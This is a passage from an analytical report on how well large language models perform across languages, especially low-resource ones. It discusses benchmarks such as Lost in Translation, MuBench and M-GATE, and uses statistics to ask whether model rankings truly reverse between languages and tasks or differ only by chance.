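A model asked in Telugu for a program has to understand Telugu but doesn't have to write it, which might explain why code suffers less than prose. The BenchMAX averages fit this explanation. Qwen2.5-7B is far worse than Gemma 2 27B at translating from English but slightly better at completing functions across the same languages.

This may not be the whole explanation, though. Coding requests often contain a good deal of material that isn't in the user's language. BenchMAX, for example, keeps function names and sample inputs and outputs in their original form. A model can guess the task from a function name like "is_prime" without understanding any of the Telugu, so a small drop in score may be weak evidence of how well it understands the language. A drop in pass rate also isn't directly comparable to a drop in a writing score, because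 a slight misreading that makes a program fail can still produce a decent story.

Models are also better at some programming languages than others, and most of these tests use Python, which models usually handle well. In *Multi-LCB*, Ivanova, Zadorozhny and colleagues (2026) asked models to solve the same competition problems in 12 programming languages. The thinking version of Qwen3-235B beat OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B 74.0% to 71.1% in Python but lost 47.7% to 70.5% in Rust. A model can therefore work out how to solve a problem but struggle to write the solution in a particular programming language.

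### Telling a reading failure from a coding failure

A pass rate alone can't show why a program failed. A better experiment would give the model each problem several times in English and several times in another language, such as Zulu, and ask it to restate the Zulu request in English before coding. A Zulu speaker would check the translated prompts and the restatements.

| Result | Likely cause |
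|---|---|
| Fails in both English and Zulu | Weak coding |
| Passes in English, fails in Zulu, and restates a sound request wrongly | Weak comprehension |
| Passes in English, fails in Zulu, but restates the request correctly | The Zulu prompt disrupts the coding itself |
| Fails with a machine translation, passes with a corrected one | A faulty test item |

Suppose a model solves 90 of 100 problems in English and 70 in Zulu, with 68 solved in both. Only the 22 problems solved in English alone can show a language effect, and some of those Zulu failures will be bad luck, since the model also solved two problems only in Zulu. If the model misstates 15 of the 22 even though the prompts are sound, comprehension is the main problem. The experiment should also include a version of each problem with only the function name and examples, because any problem the model solves in that form doesn't test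 its Zulu.

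## Which models hold up in languages with little data?

In a test published in April 2026, Google's Gemini 3 Flash held up best, but even its results were much worse in languages with little data. When a text passed through a chain of well-resourced languages, Gemini's final version met a quality threshold 97.0% of the time, compared with 59.2% when the chain included languages such as Hausa and Quechua. GLM-5, an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai, fell from 89.8% to 18.8%. Behind Gemini, the ranking depended heavily on which part of the world the languages came from.

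### Translating through four languages

Ronald Skorobogat, Ameya Prabhu and Matthias Bethge of the University of Tübingen introduced the test, called Lost in Translation, in *Round-Trip Translation Reveals What Frontier Multilingual Benchmarks Miss*. A model translates an English text through four other languages in turn and back into English. The South American chain, for example, runs from English to Portuguese, Quechua, Spanish, Guarani and back to English. As in M-GATE's translation test, the judging compares only the original and final English texts.

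The benchmark has 200 English texts and eight chains, which makes 1,600 round trips per model. Forty of the texts are academic abstracts, half from the humanities and half from science and technology. Another 40 are informal texts with slang and colloquial phrases. The remaining 120 test whether a translation keeps things like politeness, implied meaning and the links between sentences.

The judge is Grok 4.1 Fast, a model from xAI. It lists the errors in the final text under a version of MQM that deducts 1 point for a minor error, 5 for a major one and 25 for a critical one. A text passes if it scores at least 80, a common threshold for a usable translation. If scores start from 100, as they appear to, a text with four major errors and no others still passes, but one critical error fails it. No xAI model took part, so Grok could not favour its own output, but no human graders checked its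 marks.

Repeated translation makes the differences between models look larger than they are at any one step. If each of the five steps succeeded independently with probability p, the whole chain would succeed with probability p⁵. Gemini's 59.2% would then correspond to 90% success per step and GLM-5's 18.8% to 72%. In practice, the steps are not equally hard, so one weak language may cause most of the failures in a chain.

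### Can errors cancel out?

The usual objection to round trips is that they can hide translation errors. Suppose a model translates "the bank of the river" into Spanish with "banco", which means a financial bank or a bench. The model may well turn "banco" back into "bank", so the result matches the original despite the error. A chain of languages should make this less likely, because the next language may have separate words for a riverbank and a financial bank.

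Skorobogat and colleagues tested the problem by sending 60 extra texts through the same eight chains, for 480 samples per model. The texts contain idioms, ambiguous words, shifts between formal and casual language, abstract uses of physical words, and sentences whose structure becomes clear only at the end. They were harder than the main set, with an average pass rate of 41.3% compared with 52.6%, but the models ranked in nearly the same order, with a rank correlation of 0.95 between the two sets. The team also read some of the translations and found that stronger models often kept an awkward phrase throughout the chain instead of fixing it.

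This is weaker support than it sounds. Both sets of texts use round trips, so a flaw in the method could affect them in the same way and still leave the rankings in agreement. The paper doesn't report how often models repaired errors, or any check of the intermediate texts by speakers of the languages. Its comparison with user votes covers only seven well-resourced languages, so it can't confirm the rankings for Quechua.

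A model may also be able to pass by writing Spanish when asked for Guarani, since it would then lose nothing on the way back to English. The paper describes no check on the language of the intermediate texts. Nemotron-3-Nano, the weakest model in the test, passed 0% of the time through Bulgarian, Greek, Turkish and Persian but 4.5% of the time through the South American chain, slightly more often than Google's much stronger Gemma 4. Skill in Quechua and Guarani is an unlikely explanation. Most models nearly always failed on this chain, though, so they can't have benefited much from any such shortcut.

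### The fall from high-resource to low-resource chains

The table gives the percentage of texts that passed for each of the four best models. Qwen and GLM-5 ran in thinking mode, and Gemini and Gemma did not.

| Chain | Resource group | Gemini 3 Flash | Gemma 4 31B | Qwen3.5 397B | GLM-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| East Asia: Japanese, Korean, Chinese, Russian | High | 95.0 | 90.5 | 91.0 | 93.5 |
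| Central Europe: Romanian, Hungarian, German, Polish | High | 98.0 | 90.5 | 92.0 | 93.5 |
| Near East: Bulgarian, Greek, Turkish, Persian | High | 98.0 | 86.0 | 85.5 | 82.5 |
| Southeast Asia: Chinese, Thai, Vietnamese, Tagalog | Medium | 93.0 | 92.5 | 82.0 | 86.5 |
| South Asia: Hindi, Tamil, Bengali, Punjabi | Medium | 95.5 | 90.0 | 77.0 | 74.0 |
| Northern Europe: Icelandic, Swedish, Finnish, Lithuanian | Medium | 95.5 | 61.5 | 87.0 | 79.5 |
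| Africa: Swahili, Arabic, Hausa, Amharic | Low | 78.5 | 60.0 | 41.0 | 30.5 |
| South America: Portuguese, Quechua, Spanish, Guarani | Low | 40.0 | 4.0 | 15.0 | 7.0 |
| Average of the eight chains | | 86.7 | 71.9 | 71.3 | 68.4 |

Results in high-resource languages poorly predicted results in the low-resource chains. GLM-5 had the second-highest average in the high-resource group, slightly ahead of Qwen and Gemma, but did clearly worse than both in the low-resource group. DeepSeek-V3.2 without thinking fell from 81.3% to 1.0%.

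Thinking mode usually helped with the low-resource chains. It raised GLM-5's pass rate there from 1.0% to 18.8% and Qwen's from 18.2% to 28.0%, although it lowered Gemma's from 32.0% to 27.2%. Results for informal text were mixed, although the paper concludes that thinking hurts its translation. GLM-5 passed 45.9% of the informal texts with thinking and 33.1% without.

### A model that leads almost everywhere

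Gemini had the highest pass rate in seven of the eight chains and tied for first in Southeast Asia with the thinking version of Gemma. On language alone, it therefore matched or beat all 21 other model configurations in every chain. This is good evidence that rankings don't always change from one group of languages to another.

Gemini also leads in seven of the eight types of text. The results table shows Qwen ahead on science and technology abstracts, by 88.1% to 85.6%, although the paper states that Gemini leads in all eight. With only 20 such abstracts, that difference could easily be due to chance. Gemini's lead is much clearer on informal text, the hardest type, where it passed 80.3% of the time and no other model did so more than 60% of the time.

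The main limitation is that Gemini was the only proprietary model in the test, which did not include GPT-5.4 or Claude. The only OpenAI model was the open GPT-OSS-120B, which passed 1.3% of the time in the low-resource group. The results show that Gemini beat the open models, but not that it would have beaten other leading proprietary models.

M-GATE, which sends each text through only one foreign language, suggests that those models would have come much closer. Burkert and colleagues compared Gemini 3 Flash with Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 on its 50 hardest sentences. All four averaged between 3.96 and 4.22 out of 5 across the target languages, and GPT-5.5 later got the highest translation score. These averages include languages with plenty of data, so Gemini could still have a larger lead in those with the least.

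### Two models with nearly the same average

Gemma 4 31B averages 71.9% in the Lost in Translation table, and Qwen3.5 397B averages 71.3%. Qwen leads on the paper's other average, which is taken over types of text. From these averages alone, the two models might seem interchangeable.

Gemma leads by 13 points in South Asia and 19 in Africa, while Qwen leads by 25.5 in Northern Europe and 11 in South America. With 200 texts per chain, the standard error of these differences is roughly 3 to 5 points, so chance is unlikely to explain any of them. The same model also has the higher average MQM score in each of the four chains, so the choice of an 80-point threshold doesn't explain the differences either.

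The lead also depends on the type of text, with Gemma ahead by about 12 points on informal writing and Qwen ahead by about 12 on science and technology abstracts. Size doesn't explain this pattern, since Qwen has more than ten times as many parameters as Gemma and still loses in half the chains. A more likely cause is that Google and Alibaba trained their models on different mixtures of languages, but the test can't confirm this.

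The chains also don't show which language is responsible for a result. Gemma's weak result in Northern Europe might come almost entirely from Icelandic or Lithuanian, in which case its Swedish could be excellent. Skorobogat and colleagues recognise this problem and suggest testing the languages separately in future.

### Do larger models close the gap?

*MuBench* (Han, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether larger models lose less performance outside English. The benchmark consists of 12 well-known English test sets that GPT-4o translated into 60 other languages, with the same items in every language. Human experts checked about 34,000 samples in 17 of the languages. Most of the models tested are base models from 2024 and 2025, which were trained to predict text but not to follow instructions.

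The next table compares three sizes of Alibaba's Qwen2.5, given in billions of parameters. It shows how many percentage points each model's average score across languages was below its English score.

| Test | 0.5 | 7 | 72 |
|---|---|---|---|
| WinoGrande: what a pronoun refers to | 3.4 | 14.7 | 18.8 |
| HellaSwag: how a passage continues | 20.5 | 36.9 | 28.8 |
| BMLAMA: facts | 39.6 | 28.4 | 19.8 |
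| MultiNLI: whether one sentence follows from another | 25.9 | 18.1 | 5.5 |

As models get larger, the gap between English and other languages narrows on facts and sentence inference but widens on pronouns. The pronoun result is partly misleading, because guessing gives 50% on WinoGrande and the smallest model scored only about 54% in English, which left little room for a gap. The largest model scored 78% in English and 59% on average. It did better than the smallest model in every language, but the improvement was largest in English. Han and colleagues conclude that the gap starts to close only when a model gets near the top of the scale in English.

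Training seems to matter at least as much as size. Gemma 3 27B had a smaller gap than Qwen2.5 72B on three of these four tests, despite fewer than half as many parameters. On HellaSwag, its gap was 14.3 points, compared with 28.8 for Qwen, and its average score was higher.

MuBench's results for GPT-4o are less useful. GPT-4o averaged 0.65 out of 1 in German and 0.70 in Irish, but it is unlikely to know Irish better than German. Unlike most of the base models, it had to give exactly the expected answer, so it may have lost points for formatting. It also answered questions that it had translated itself.

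Newer models are better in low-resource languages, whatever their size. Across M-GATE's models, released between May 2024 and June 2026, the average translation score in the ten least-resourced languages rose from 0.33 to 0.51 out of 1. In the best-resourced languages, it rose only from 0.82 to 0.85, partly because there was less room to improve. The best recent models reach about 0.74 in the low-resource group. MuBench's findings about size may therefore not apply to 2026 frontier models.

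### Models trained for a region

A developer can also train a model for languages that large companies neglect. Sailor2, for example, starts from Qwen2.5 and adds training in 13 Southeast Asian languages. MuBench's scores by language show where the 8-billion-parameter version improved on the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model it was built from, and where it got worse.

| Language | Qwen2.5 7B | Sailor2 8B |
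|---|---|---|
| Javanese | 0.38 | 0.48 |
| Burmese | 0.32 | 0.41 |
| Tagalog | 0.43 | 0.51 |
| Dutch | 0.49 | 0.39 |
| Polish | 0.48 | 0.37 |
| Korean | 0.48 | 0.37 |

The gains and losses are about the same size. Of the two models, Sailor2 is clearly better in Javanese and worse in Polish, so the extra training made their ranking depend on the language.

*L3Cube-IndicQuest v2* (2026) compared Gemma 4 31B, a strong general model, with Sarvam 30B, a model of similar size trained for Indian languages, on factual questions in ten languages. Gemma scored higher in every language, with scores from 56.9% to 66.9%, compared with 33.2% to 48.7% for Sarvam. The gap was widest in Hindi, at 28.3 percentage points. The two models differ in many ways besides their training languages, so the result doesn't show that the Indian-language training was useless.

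A larger Sarvam model did better on *VakyArth* (2026), which tests whether models understand implied and context-dependent meaning in Hindi, Punjabi, Tamil and Malayalam. On its multiple-choice questions, Gemma 4 31B scored 0.86, Sarvam 105B 0.77 and Cohere's Command A 0.74. On translation, the COMET scores were 0.81 for Gemma, 0.78 for Command A and 0.66 for Sarvam. Command A scored slightly higher than Gemma, 0.46 to 0.43, on questions about what follows from a sentence. Gemma was the best model overall, but the order of the other two depended on the task.

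*IndicDBBench* (2026) tests how accurately models turn questions into database queries, comparing English with the average of Hindi, Bengali, Marathi, Tamil and Telugu. Sarvam 105B's accuracy was 7.0 percentage points lower in the Indian languages, about the same drop as for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna (6.5) and GPT-5.4 Mini (6.1). Gemma 3 27B's accuracy fell by 18.6 points. Regional training may have helped Sarvam keep its drop about as small as OpenAI's, though it evidently didn't eliminate the gap. Accuracy usually fell less in Hinglish, which mixes Hindi and English, than in the five Indian languages.

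### Frontier models in Indian, African and American languages

Gemini has led other tests of low-resource languages too. *IndicParam* (2025) tests general knowledge and knowledge of the languages themselves. In its low-resource group of four Indian languages, Gemini 2.5 scored 54.9%, followed by GPT-5 with 44.9%, Claude 4.5 with 42.0% and DeepSeek 3.2 with 41.6%. No model except Gemini reached 50% in any of the four. These models are a generation or more old, but the test includes the GPT and Claude models that *Lost in Translation* lacks, and Gemini led them by at least ten points.

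The ranking of two Gemini models can also depend on the language. *IndicIFEval* (2026) tests whether models follow instructions that a program can check, in 14 Indian languages. Gemini 3 Pro averaged 62.6 and the cheaper Gemini 3 Flash 62.1. Pro was ahead in eight languages and Flash in six, with differences of up to 6.1 points, though some of the smaller ones may be due to chance. The proprietary models' scores consistently fell less than those of the best open models when the language changed from English to an Indian one. The open models' scores fell most in languages such as Odia and Sanskrit.

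The evidence for African languages is older. *African Languages AI Safety Readiness Report* (2026) draws on results for models such as Gemini 2.0 and GPT-4.1. On average, every model did better in English than in African languages. At sorting texts by topic, Gemini 2.0 did about as well in Swahili, Zulu, Kinyarwanda and Amharic as in English. Results were weakest in languages such as Wolof. Sorting texts requires reading a language but not writing it, so Gemini's success is consistent with the much lower pass rates for translation through Swahili, Hausa and Amharic.

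M-GATE separately scores the indigenous American languages that the South American chain in Lost in Translation combines. Across all its models, translation scores averaged 0.30 for Quechua and 0.31 for Guarani, compared with 0.89 for Portuguese. The low scores agree well with the chain's collapse and suggest that both indigenous languages contributed to it. Many of M-GATE's models are small or old, so the best ones probably score above these averages.

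Better data can help, but some languages gain more than others. *Improving Indigenous Language Machine Translation with Synthetic Data and Language-Specific Preprocessing* (2026) describes specialised translation systems trained partly on artificial examples. The extra examples raised the chrF++ score by 3.97 points for Aymara, 2.00 for Guarani and 0.71 for Quechua, which already had a large set of curated training texts. Aymara's score remained low despite having the largest gain.

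### Is "low-resource" one slice or many?

"Low-resource" is a useful category for predicting how much worse a typical model will do in a language, because the amount of text on the web explains much of how hard a language is for such a model. M-GATE compared each language's average translation score with the logarithm of its share of Common Crawl, a large public collection of web pages, and found a correlation of 0.86, which accounts for about three quarters of the variation between languages.

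Even the average model does well in some languages with little data. Maltese makes up only about 0.003% of the collection but scored 0.74, far above Guarani. Burkert and colleagues suggest that Maltese has more carefully translated text than its share of the web implies because it is an official EU language.

Even widely spoken languages can be scarce online. The World Bank's *How well does AI speak your language?* reports that English accounts for nearly half of all web addresses. Hindi has 345 million native speakers but, by MuBench's figures, makes up only 0.31% of the text in Common Crawl.

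Models also cost more to use in low-resource languages, and how much more depends on the developer. Companies charge by the token, the unit of text that a model processes. With Google's models, Khmer takes 2.2 times as many tokens per character as English, and Tigrinya takes 3.4 times as many. With Mistral's and NVIDIA's models, both languages take between 10 and 13 times as many, so a model that is cheap in English may be expensive in Khmer.

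A ranking of models has to split low-resource languages into many groups. Gemma passed 60% of the time in the African chain but 4% in the South American one, although both are low-resource. It did about as well through the African languages as through those of Northern Europe, while Qwen did more than twice as well through the Northern European ones. Averaging the two low-resource chains puts Gemma ahead of Qwen, by 32% to 28%, which would mislead someone who needed Guarani, because Qwen passed 15% of the time in the South American chain to Gemma's 4%. Neither is much use for Guarani, though, and even Gemini fails the South American chain more often than it passes.

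## How much of the reordering is real, and how much is chance?

Some of the reordering is real, but chance could explain many of the changes in order among leading models. The clearest real case so far is between two open models, Gemma 4 and Qwen3.5, which each beat the other by at least 19 points in a different part of the world. Claude's lead over GPT-5.4 in code is about 2.4 times its standard error, so it is probably real too. Gemini's lead over GPT-5.4 at staying in the least-resourced languages is based on 14 languages and could easily be chance.

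### The parts of a score

Whether two models change places depends on how their particular strengths compare with the gap in their overall strength. To see why, split each score into parts:

y(m, l, t) = μ + M(m) + L(l) + T(t) + ML(m, l) + MT(m, t) + LT(l, t) + MLT(m, l, t) + e

| Term | Meaning |
|---|---|
| μ | The average of all scores |
| M | How strong the model is overall |
| L | How easy the language is for the average model |
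| T | How easy the task is for the average model |
| ML | How well this model does in this language, beyond what M and L predict |
| MT | How well this model does on this task, beyond what M and T predict |
| LT | How easy this task is in this language for every model, for instance because of a badly translated exam |
| MLT | A strength or weakness of one model on one task in one language, such as writing stories in Thai |
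| e | Noise, which would change with other test items or another run |

When two models take the same test, the terms that don't involve the model (μ, L, T and LT) are equal for both and cancel out. The difference between their scores is the gap in overall strength, plus the differences in ML, MT and MLT, plus noise. The order can change from one slice to another only if the interactions or the noise outweigh the gap.

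In the invented example below, model A is 6 points stronger than B overall, A is relatively good at translation, and B is relatively good at code.

| Size of interaction | Model | Translation | Code | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 points | A | 55 | 71 | 63 |
| 2 points | B | 45 | 69 | 57 |
| 5 points | A | 58 | 68 | 63 |
| 5 points | B | 42 | 72 | 57 |

An interaction of 2 points raises one model's score by 2 and lowers the other's by 2. This changes the gap between them by 4, and A stays ahead on both tasks. An interaction of 5 points changes the gap by 10, and B overtakes A in code. Each model's average is the same in both cases.

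Real scores include some interactions that reverse the order of two models and some that don't. In the 2025 WMT human evaluation, Gemini 2.5 Pro beat Claude 4 by 1.9 points in Czech–German and 29.8 in English–Icelandic. The average gap is 15.9 points, and the interaction changes it by 14.0 either way, which is large but not quite enough for Claude to overtake Gemini. For Gemma and Qwen in the African and Northern European chains of Lost in Translation, the average gap is only 3.3 points, and the interaction changes it by 22.3 either way, easily enough to reverse the order.

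Mahmood, Abdaljalil and Kurban (2026), in *Rank Reversal in Multilingual LLM Judges*, estimate interactions with a standard method called double centering, which subtracts the model's average and the language's average from each score and adds back the overall average. For the four best models in *Lost in Translation*, this method attributes 86% of the variance in pass rates to differences between the chains of languages, 7% to differences in the models' overall strength, and 7% to interactions and noise. With 200 texts per chain, sampling error should account for only about a fourteenth of that last 7%.

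Gemini 3 Flash accounts for most of the difference in overall strength. Among the other three models, overall strength explains only 5% of the variance within chains, and interactions explain nearly all the rest. That is why Gemini leads almost everywhere while the order of the other three varies.

The exact percentages depend on the scale. Gemini leads GLM-5 by 1.5 points in East Asia and 48 in Africa, partly because neither model can gain much above 93%. A scale that stretches the scores near 100%, for example, would make some interactions smaller. But rescaling can't change which model is ahead in a given chain, so any real reversals would remain.

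### Is translation a proxy for everything else?

If translation skill predicted all other multilingual skills, one test could replace many. Issaka, Rosas Gonzalez and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Translation as a Scalable Proxy for Multilingual Evaluation*, using 14 open models, nine benchmarks and seven translation metrics. For Phi-4, a Microsoft model they present as representative, the median correlation between translation quality and other scores was 0.91 when translation quality was measured with xCOMET, 0.89 with MetricX and 0.63 with chrF++.

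These correlations are calculated across languages within one model. A high value means that Phi-4 does badly at reading comprehension in the languages it translates badly. Even when the correlations are high, the model that translates best may not be the best at reading comprehension, as another invented example shows.

| Model | Task | German | Swahili | Guarani |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Translation | 90 | 60 | 30 |
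| A | Reading | 80 | 50 | 20 |
| B | Translation | 80 | 50 | 20 |
| B | Reading | 90 | 60 | 30 |

Within each model, the correlation between the two tasks is 1, yet A is better at translation and B is better at reading in every language. In terms of the decomposition, Issaka and colleagues found a strong language effect that different tasks share. Different models share it too. *DEPART* (2026) ranked 62 languages by each of seven open models' scores on a reading test and compared the rankings. Their agreement was 0.696 on Kendall's W, where 0 means no agreement and 1 means identical rankings.

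The correlations are also less reliable than their medians make them look. Some are based on only three languages, which Issaka and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation. Belebele, the reading test with the most languages, takes its passages from FLORES-200, which is also one of the translation sets. When the team split the languages by resources, the median correlation with Belebele stayed at 0.86 or above in the low and medium groups but fell to 0.35 among high-resource languages. For the mathematics test MGSM, the median was −0.3 in the medium group, although that group has very few languages. For Gemma 3 27B, the correlation between MGSM and one translation metric was −0.74.

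The paper's table of raw scores also appears to contain an error. It gives Phi-4 a chrF++ score of 69.6 in Fulfulde, a West African language, and only 51.4 in French, evidently because the translation columns are shifted by a row. The correlations presumably use the correctly aligned scores, since misaligned ones would have greatly weakened them.

Translation is therefore a reasonable way to guess where a given model will struggle, and Issaka and colleagues recommend using it this way. Using it to choose between models requires a correlation across models, which tends to be lower. M-GATE found a correlation of 0.56 between translation and recognising grammatical errors.

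### Is there one general ability?

Factor analysis provides better evidence that models keep their order. It is a way to find hidden variables that would explain why scores on different tests rise and fall together. If models that did well on one test also did well on the others, a single variable, called a general factor, would explain most of the differences between the models' scores.

Several studies have found such a factor. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) found that one factor accounted for 75% of the variance in 156 models' scores on ten benchmarks. Zhu's *One Capability or Many?* (2026) analysed 96 model configurations on 12 benchmarks. Every pair of benchmarks correlated positively, with an average rank correlation of 0.79, and the largest of three factors accounted for 74.5% of the variance that the benchmarks share.

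But the number of factors depends on the method and the data. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) describes an earlier study that found three factors, the largest of which, comprehension, explained only 33% of the shared variance. Zhu cites another study that found eight.

Part of the general factor is progress over time, because newer models do better on nearly everything. When Zhu adjusted the scores for release date, the largest factor's share fell to 59.6%, but the size of the drop is very uncertain, and its 95% interval includes zero. Zhu also used eleven of the benchmarks to predict scores on each of the other four, which test professional and agentic work. The average of the eleven scores explained 77% of the variance, and three factors explained 81%, so one number captures most of the differences between these models. The small gain from using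 three factors disappeared with prediction methods based on decision trees, though those methods were less accurate overall.

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion. A single capability score predicts benchmark results well, but which of two models does better can still depend on the field. The paper cites an analysis that found a second component, "Claudiness", meaning strong coding with weak vision and mathematics. Claude's coding lead in the George Mason comparison fits that profile.

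Zhu's set of abilities doesn't include translation or writing in other languages, so these results don't settle whether multilingual skills form a single ability. But they do support a reasonable starting assumption that a model with a large overall lead will also lead on most multilingual tests.

### Why the correlation shrinks among the best models

Most of these studies mix strong models with weak ones, which makes a general factor easy to find. Suppose a model's score on each of two tasks is its general ability plus a strength specific to that task. If general ability varies between models with standard deviation G, and each specific strength varies independently with standard deviation S, the correlation between the tasks is

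r = G² / (G² + S²).

Suppose S, the spread in task-specific strengths, is 5 points. Across models of all sizes, G, the spread in general ability, might be 15 points, which gives a correlation of 0.90 between tasks. Among frontier models, G might be only 3 points, and the correlation falls to 0.26 even though S is the same. If general ability and task-specific strengths are both normally distributed, two randomly chosen models would swap places between the tasks 14% of the time in the mixed group and 41% of the time in the frontier group. A strong general factor across all models is therefore compatible with frequent reversals among the best ones.

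*BenchScope* (2026) gives an extreme example of how much the choice of models matters. Across 4,576 models, all 15 pairs of benchmarks correlated positively. But in a subset of 188 models, the rank correlation between MATH (a mathematics test) and MuSR (a reasoning test) was −0.635. A narrower range of ability should only pull a correlation towards zero, so the negative value must reflect either a real trade-off or how those 188 models ended up in the subset.

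### Do models keep their order from one language to another?

On exam-style questions, model rankings mostly agree across languages. *Gold vs. Translation* (2026) compared rankings of 29 models on translated versions of the exam set MMLU. Kendall's tau between languages was 0.91 to 0.94, so about 96% of model pairs were in the same order in both languages. Three native benchmarks agreed nearly as well with the translated exams in the same language, and each had the same top five models. Tau fell to 0.51, or about three quarters of pairs in the same order, on SwedishFacts, a test of facts about Sweden.

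*INCLUDE-2.0* (2026) covers 91 languages. Gemini 3.5 Flash has the highest average score and leads in 55 of them. Other models score higher in the remaining 36, but the difference is statistically significant in only eight. The rankings for individual languages correlate strongly with the overall ranking, though the correlation is weakest for Oromo, Tangale, Maithili, Jju and Ewe.

One would expect that many narrow losses from a model with a small lead and some noise. If Gemini's true lead over a rival were one standard error in every language, the rival would still score higher in about 14 of the 91. With several rivals, Gemini would trail at least one of them in more languages than that. The eight significant losses are harder to attribute to chance. A rival exactly as good as Gemini would beat it significantly in only about two languages by chance, though testing against many rivals would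 raise that number.

User votes suggest that rankings change more from one language to another. *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading* (2026) ranks models separately in the 15 languages with the most votes on Arena, and the same model can be near the top in one language and much lower in another. But ranks don't show how far apart the models' ratings are, and when many models have similar ratings, a tiny difference can move one of them several places.

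### Error margins for the five-model study

We can estimate error margins for the George Mason study from its published figures. If a model passes a share p of n independent items, the standard error of that share is

√(p(1 − p) / n).

To get the standard error of the difference between two models, square their standard errors, add them and take the square root.

Mukherjee and colleagues scored the models' code on 203 items. Claude passed 85.5% and GPT-5.4 passed 76.0%, with standard errors of 2.5 and 3.0 points. Claude's 9.5-point lead has a standard error of 3.9 points, so it is 2.4 standard errors above zero, with a 95% interval from about 2 to 17 points. Llama's lead over Gemini, 65.1% to 64.5%, is about an eighth of its standard error, so those two models are effectively tied.

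Two considerations pull the Claude result in opposite directions:

- **Shared items:** Both models attempted the same problems, so only the problems that one solved and the other failed matter. Claude solved 19 more than GPT-5.4 in total. If it alone solved 29 problems and GPT-5.4 alone solved 10, the lead would rise to about 3 standard errors.
- **Several comparisons:** Five models make ten pairs. A strict correction for testing all ten would require about 2.8 standard errors, more than the 2.4 calculated here.

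The results for each item would settle the first point, but the paper reports only totals.

The long-form writing scores in resource class 0 are much less certain. That class has 14 languages, and the paper mentions 52 prompts, or about four per language. Gemini's share of outputs in the right language was 15.4 points higher than GPT-5.4's. If all 52 outputs were independent, that lead would be 2.1 standard errors. If each model used the right language for either all or none of the prompts in a given language, there would be only 14 independent results, and the lead would be 1.1 standard errors. Qwen's 2.6-point lead over GPT-5.4, its only win over that model in the study, is at most 0.3 standard errors.

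### Test items that come in groups

The same problem affects many multilingual tests, because their items are rarely independent. A hard question is usually hard in every language, and related languages tend to be similarly hard for a model. The code set has 203 items for 203 languages, presumably one each. Suppose these fall into groups of ten related languages, and the difference between Claude and GPT-5.4 on one item correlates at 0.2 with the difference on another in the same group. The variance of the average difference would then be 1 + 9 × 0.2 = 2.8 times as large as with independent items, and Claude's lead would fall to 1.5 standard errors.

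Repeated items can make a test look far more precise than it is. In the WMT25 instruction task, each model answered the same 90 linguistic puzzles in 15 languages, for a total of 1,350 answers. Claude 4 scored 6.3 points more than GPT-4.1. That lead is about 3.7 standard errors if all the answers are independent, but only about 1 if a model's result on a puzzle is the same in every language. The real figure is somewhere in between. Claude 4's second place in 14 of the 15 languages is also weaker evidence than it sounds, because the puzzles were the same each time.

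A model's lead on the languages in a test may also not carry over to other languages. In *From tests to effect sizes*, Sälevä, Ataman and Lignos (2025) studied this with models that find names in text, scored on 61 datasets. One version of the Glot500 model beat another by an average of 2.0 points. That lead was 4.0 standard errors when they used all the datasets, but only 1.35 when they repeatedly drew ten of them. A tester can therefore be confident that a model is better on the languages tested but unsure whether it would be better on another ten.

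### Judges, prompts and settings

LLM judges also add noise to the scores. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) repeatedly asked judges to score the same answers and found that 44.7% of the variance in single scores was noise. Averaging over many answers removes most of this noise, but not the effect of which judge is used. In the default set-up of *CyclicJudge* (2026), the choice of judge accounted for more than 94% of the variance in a model's benchmark score.

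The choice of judge changes the order of models only if a judge is harsher on some models than on others, or if different models get different judges. Mahmood and colleagues had six models judge the same software agents' work, with prompts in eight languages. GPT-4o gave scores that averaged 35.6 points higher than GPT-5.4's in English but 11.3 points lower in Spanish. If a tester used one of these judges for some models and the other for the rest, changing only the language of the prompt could change which models came first.

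The wording of the judge's instructions also affects scores. *Prompting Strategy Effects Depend on the Judge* (2026) found that the choice of judge explained 8.7% of the variance in scores, the prompting method 1.2%, and the interaction between the two 5.6%, so a prompt that makes one judge stricter may do little to another. For summaries, the choice of judge alone explained 43.8%.

Judges can also create apparent reversals between languages. *Cross-Lingual Stability of LLM Judges Under Controlled Generation* (2026) ranked six models in Estonian, Finnish, Hungarian and English. It then shuffled the language labels many times to see how often chance would produce as many reversals as the real data. Rankings for grammar and fluency were stable. For coherence, five of the 15 pairs of models switched order between Estonian and each of the other languages, which is at the edge of statistical significance.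 The paper attributes these reversals to the judges because it generated the texts the same way in every language.

Adding test items doesn't fix these problems. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) explains that noise from items and repeated runs averages out, but the effect of a fixed choice, such as the temperature setting or the scoring method, remains until the tester varies that choice. Thinking mode is another such choice, and it changed the order of models on M-GATE.

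### How much can five models show?

Some studies compare whole rankings with a rank correlation, but five models are too few for that. Five models can be ranked in 120 orders. If the rankings on two tasks were independent, they would have a 1 in 120 chance of matching perfectly and the same chance of being exact opposites, so a perfect correlation in either direction has a probability of 1.7%. Swapping two neighbouring models in one of two identical rankings lowers Spearman's rank correlation from 1 to 0.9. A correlation at least that strong in either direction occurs by chance 8.3% of the time, so only a perfect one is significant at the 5% level.

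In the George Mason study, the rank correlation between working code and translation from English is 0.5. Unrelated rankings would produce a correlation at least that high about 22% of the time, so the result isn't significant and doesn't establish that the two tasks rank models alike. It doesn't show that the rankings differ either, because two tasks measuring exactly the same ability could easily produce a correlation of 0.5 if some of the models were nearly tied. With ten models, a correlation of about 0.65 would be significant.

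### Which reversals survive?

A reversal consists of two differences in opposite directions, and both must be larger than chance would explain. Mahmood and colleagues use this rule and find significant reversals in 7 of the 15 pairs of judges. But they chose the two languages for each test after seeing where the reversal was largest, which makes chance findings more likely.

A question-answering test in Sälevä and colleagues is an unusually clear example of real reordering, because it has error margins for every language. Of two small models, Clarus-7B was significantly better in English, Spanish, Russian and Thai, and Gemma 2 9B in German, Turkish, Chinese and Vietnamese. Their averages over 12 languages differed by only 0.3 points. A third model, Aya Expanse 8B, beat both in all 12.

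The table applies the rule to that pair and to reversals from the earlier comparisons.

| Models | Reversal | Size of the differences | Beyond chance? |
|---|---|---|---|
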